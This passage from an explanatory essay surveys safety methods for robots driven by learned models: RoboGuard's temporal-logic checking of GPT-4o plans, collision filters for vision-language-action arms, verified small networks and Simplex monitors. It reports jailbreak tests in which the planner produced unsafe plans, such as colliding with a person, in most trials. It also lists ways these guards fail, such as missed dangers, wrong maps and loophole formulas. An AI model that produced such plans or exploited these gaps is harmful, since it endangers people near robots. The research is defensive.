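2. During the mission, a second language model, also GPT-4o, receives the rules, the list of commands and the current map. It reasons through each rule in writing and turns it into formulas of temporal logic. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't talk it out of a rule.
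3. A program joins the formulas with ∧ into one specification. It converts this into an automaton, a diagram of states that changes state with each command in the plan.
4. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects the plan and enforces the specification instead.

If the map contains a region called `construction_area_1`, the second model might write □¬goto(construction_area_1), and RoboGuard would then reject any plan that includes that goto command. Unlike the inspection rover's agent, this planner writes a new plan for each request, so RoboGuard has to check every one.

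The team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and tried each version on three randomised maps. This gave 210 trials for each way of making the request. When they asked directly, the planner nearly always refused. With the most effective method of getting round these refusals, the planner produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard let one through in 2.3% of trials. That rate rose to 5.2%, or about 11 trials in 210, when the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's formulas. All ten harmless tasks still worked. In tests on maps of an office building, leaving out the written reasoning raised the rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

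On a real Jackal, the type of rover from the nuclear store, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. From this result alone, we can be 95% confident only that less than about 8% of such requests would get through, so it is compatible with the rates in simulation.

### If the formulas or the map are wrong

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always enforces its specification, whatever plan the language model proposes. An engineer who wants to conclude that the robot is safe needs two more premises:

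(the robot obeys the specification) ∧ (the specification rules out every danger on the map) ∧ (the map matches the world) ⇒ the robot acts safely

The theorem guarantees only that the automaton enforces its specification. If the second language model overlooks a danger, the specification allows it and the theorem still holds. The team trace the failures in their tests to the step where this model identifies dangers. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The planner and the second model were both GPT-4o, so they may overlook the same dangers.

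The simulated trials did not test the third premise, because RoboGuard read the same map that defined the scene. In one trial on the real robot, the planner received a request to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula to enforce and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a formula and kept the robot away. If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have generated the formula that prevented the collision.

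The vocabulary of the formulas causes trouble too. `goto` names a destination and finds its own route, so □¬goto(construction_area_1) does not stop the robot from driving through the construction area on its way elsewhere. `inspect` also drives the robot to the object, so the second model has to forbid that command separately. For rules about obstruction, its instructions suggest a formula of this form:

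□(goto(exit) ⇒ ◇¬goto(exit))

The formula is meant to make the robot move on, but any later command satisfies it, including `answer`, which only replies to the user. A robot could therefore drive to the exit, answer a question and stay there. A statement about the robot's position, like at(x, y) in the rover's contracts, would rule this out.

### From images to movements

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes vision-language-action models (VLAs) as models that extend pretrained vision-language models to generate low-level robot actions. In a typical setup, the model receives an instruction, the arm's joint positions and images from two cameras, one on the wrist. It outputs a series of gripper settings and small hand movements. It learns from demonstrations in which people steer the arm by remote control.

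VLAs are far too large for the verifiers that can prove properties of small networks. Engineers therefore often leave the model as it is and add a safety filter, which corrects each movement before the arm makes it. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which measures how far the robot is from danger. Here h could be the distance between hand and obstacle. The filter allows only movements for which

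rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. With α = 10 per second, the hand may approach at up to 50 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres from the obstacle, but only at 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. The distance can then shrink no faster than h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>, which never reaches zero. Among the allowed movements, the filter picks the one closest to the VLA's.

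This argument holds however the VLA behaves, provided that the filter has the correct location of the obstacle and the arm moves exactly as commanded. In practice, other learned models often locate the obstacle.

### A filter that prevents collisions and spoils the task

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a filter on a real Franka arm with two VLAs, π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Without the filter, the arm collided in all 80 runs. With it, the arm never collided, but often failed at the task. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which it completed the task:

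| Model and task | No filter (always collided) | Filter only | Filter and varied demonstrations | Filter and avoidance demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the filter pushing the arm into situations not covered by the demonstrations, which all followed the direct path. They retrained the models after replacing 150 of the 200 demonstrations, either with varied paths to the goal with no obstacle in the way or with paths around an obstacle. The retrained models still needed the filter. Without it, π<sub>0.5</sub> avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on the varied paths and 65% after training on the paths around an obstacle.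 With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The filtered arm made 240 runs without a collision under the conditions in the table, which gives 95% confidence that its collision rate under those conditions is below about 1.3%. But the conditions were fairly easy for a filter, because there was only one obstacle, it was stationary, and only the hand was checked.

### Guarding the whole arm against moving objects

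Collisions with an object are harder to prevent when it moves or when the robot's forearm can hit it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the object in the camera image. In simulations with six kinds of object motion, including a stationary object, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. This strict criterion counts any episode in which the object is disturbed by more than a millimetre. When only contact between robot and object was counted, the share fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. In tests of a small real arm on four placement tasks, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

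Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In tests where the object moves 30 centimetres away, the arm collided in 22.44% of episodes with camera-based tracking and still in 18.43% when the filter received the object's exact shape and motion. The filter updates its commands only 20 times a second, approximates how the forearm moves and leaves the upper arm unguarded. It sometimes finds no movement that satisfies all its conditions and then executes the VLA's original one. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

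*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding from collisions. In 1,600 simulated episodes with stationary obstacles, the learned model π<sub>0.5</sub> avoided collisions 23.1% of the time without a filter, 73.0% with an earlier filter that protects only the hand, and 91.2% with the new one. The new filter had a third as many collisions as the earlier one, but the arm completed the task safely about equally often (in 52.1% and 54.4% of episodes), because the additional collisions prevented were mostly replaced by unfinished tasks.

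In principle, a filter that covers the whole robot and its surroundings should allow no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute those that still occurred to obstacles the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial, which shows that the system can run fast enough but doesn't provide a failure rate. They note that the filter would fail against a sufficiently fast obstacle, because the map would lag behind or the arm couldn't move away in time.

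### A small network between the large model and the motors

Engineers can also build a boundary into the learned controller. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split it in two. A large model processes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers z, each between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, receives z together with readings s from a safety sensor and chooses the action. For a wheeled indoor robot, s consists of 11 lidar distances, and a typical requirement would be:

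for every z: obstacle close ahead in s ⇒ action ≠ forward

This must hold for every z, so it covers anything the large model might output, including a complete misreading of the scene. The team used a tool to find regions of the small network's input range where the requirements hold. For the indoor robot in simulation, the tool certified 78.9% of the range with a custom large model and 91.2% with a VLA. The certificate is statistical, and the requirements may fail in up to 0.5% of the certified range. Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

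On a real Stretch robot, the controller had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, compared with 5 in 18 without it, and reached its goal in 11 episodes either way. Eighteen episodes without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 15%. In simulation, however, the shield reduced the VLA version's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%, although it replaced only 1.13% of that version's actions.

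The proof also depends on what the sensor can detect. In the simulated version, the 11 rays cover the half-circle in front of the robot, so neighbouring rays are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of 1 metre, and a table leg could stand between them. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that some rules, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table, can't be written in terms of lidar readings.

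### The Simplex arrangement

Besides using a filter to adjust a learned controller's commands, engineers can transfer control to a different controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex arrangement, in which a capable but unverified controller runs alongside a simple, verifiable one. A monitor switches control to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

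Let S be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the simple controller keeps the robot safe. The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if every state the robot could reach before the next check is in S. This argument uses an invariant, like the one for the lane-keeping car, and requires knowing the limits of the motors but nothing else about the learned controller.

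A delivery robot that drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and checks its surroundings every 0.2 seconds may travel 0.2 metres before the next check and then needs 0.5 metres to stop. Its monitor must therefore brake unless the way is clear for 0.7 metres. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover another 1.2 metres in that time, so the monitor must brake while they are still at least 1.9 metres away. A sensor that recognises people only within 1.5 metres would be too late, even if the braking software is perfect. The software in Uber's car in Tempe also recognised the emergency too late to stop.

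Danger can also come from a direction the monitor covers poorly. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a shield for robots that navigate among simulated people. The shield prevented at least 82% of the contacts that stopping would have avoided, but when people crossed from the side or rear, it could use only a short prediction of their movements. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, found that depth measurements and the robot's recent movements predicted collisions better than signals from the learned navigation model. This is a good reason to give the monitor its own sensors rather than rely on the model's confidence. Pham's guard reduced the number of colliding steps by 62% to 98% across five navigation models.

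The arrangement also needs a safe fallback, and stopping is not always one. A stationary rover in an empty corridor is safe, but a drone would fall if it stopped its rotors in mid-air, and an arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps pressing. Adjusting the learned controller's action slightly may not help either, because Pham found that safe actions close to the preferred one were rarely available.

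*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes an ordered list of fallbacks. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in which the robot may operate. If that fails, it backs up to a recent position from which it had safe options, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper also recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot can stay safe by stopping constantly and still do no useful work.

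The larger the set S that engineers can certify, the more freedom the learned controller has. If they can prove the braking controller safe only at walking pace, the learned controller must also stay at walking pace. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots with a method that calculates the safe region for the current situation and switches between several safe controllers.

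### Large models as assistants

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a general design for such robots. Large models would interpret the scene, suggest plans and draft specifications, but would not control the robot directly. They would pass their results through explicit symbolic interfaces, such as a list of objects with their positions and relations, to ordinary software that would reason about them. A Simplex arrangement would protect the robot while it operates.

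Along with a label such as "pedestrian", an interface would carry the evidence for the classification, where and for how long it is valid, how uncertain it is, and in which conditions to trust it. The model could also report "unknown". Wherever engineers can state formally what a correct output is, an independent program would check the output, as Lean checked the AI-written proofs for the drone. Engineers could then replace a model without verifying the whole robot again, if the new model satisfies the same contract and interface requirements.

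Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and do not compare their design with others experimentally. They acknowledge the design's main weakness, which is that the software can reason flawlessly from a wrong description of the scene, such as one that omits a pedestrian. RoboGuard already works much as they propose and has the same weakness.

### What an interface costs

Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" from elsewhere in AI that methods which make good use of more data and computing power tend to outperform those that build in human knowledge. This is the starting point of the argument for learning the whole path from images to movements. A symbolic interface builds in human knowledge because its designer decides in advance what information the rest of the robot receives. For example, a description that lists only a sponge and its position omits that the sponge is stuck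 under a plate, whereas a VLA can use anything visible in the image.

The Tempe crash shows that losing information at a hand-designed interface can also be a safety problem. A rule at one such interface in Uber's system discarded an object's past positions, so the path predictor could not use them. An end-to-end system would not have had that rule, but nobody could have inspected such a system for a similar fault.

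Few experiments compare the designs on the same task, so it is hard to say how much an interface reduces performance. Corsi and colleagues come close with their simulated indoor robot. In one version, the large model passed on a hand-designed description of 12 numbers, which gave the target to approach, the positions of all three possible targets, and the robot's own position and direction. In the other, a VLA passed on 16 numbers whose meaning it had learned.

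| | Hand-designed description | Learned description |
|---|---|---|
| Success without shield | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Collisions without shield | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Success with shield | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| Collisions with shield | 0% | 0% |

The learned description did better until the shield began to intervene. The two versions used different models and training methods, so the interface may not explain the difference. Still, a design that does better in a comparison without safety measures can lose its advantage once they are in place.

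Engineers can use different designs for different parts of a robot. A filter that prevents collisions needs an interface only for distances and speeds, and a VLA can still learn everything else from images. The filter's guarantee does not depend on the VLA, so it still holds after retraining, although engineers would have to measure task success again. For a robot arm, this seems better than making every skill depend on a list of objects.

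Rules about meaning, such as keeping out of hazardous areas or not leaving a glass at the edge of a table, need a description of the scene. At present only another learned model can supply one in an unfamiliar building, so Zheng and colleagues' design can't prove that the description is right. But engineers can compare the description with the real scene and count how often it leaves out a person or a hazard, much as the TaxiNet team counted wrong headings. If a VLA never produces a description, they can count only the accidents and near misses that follow.
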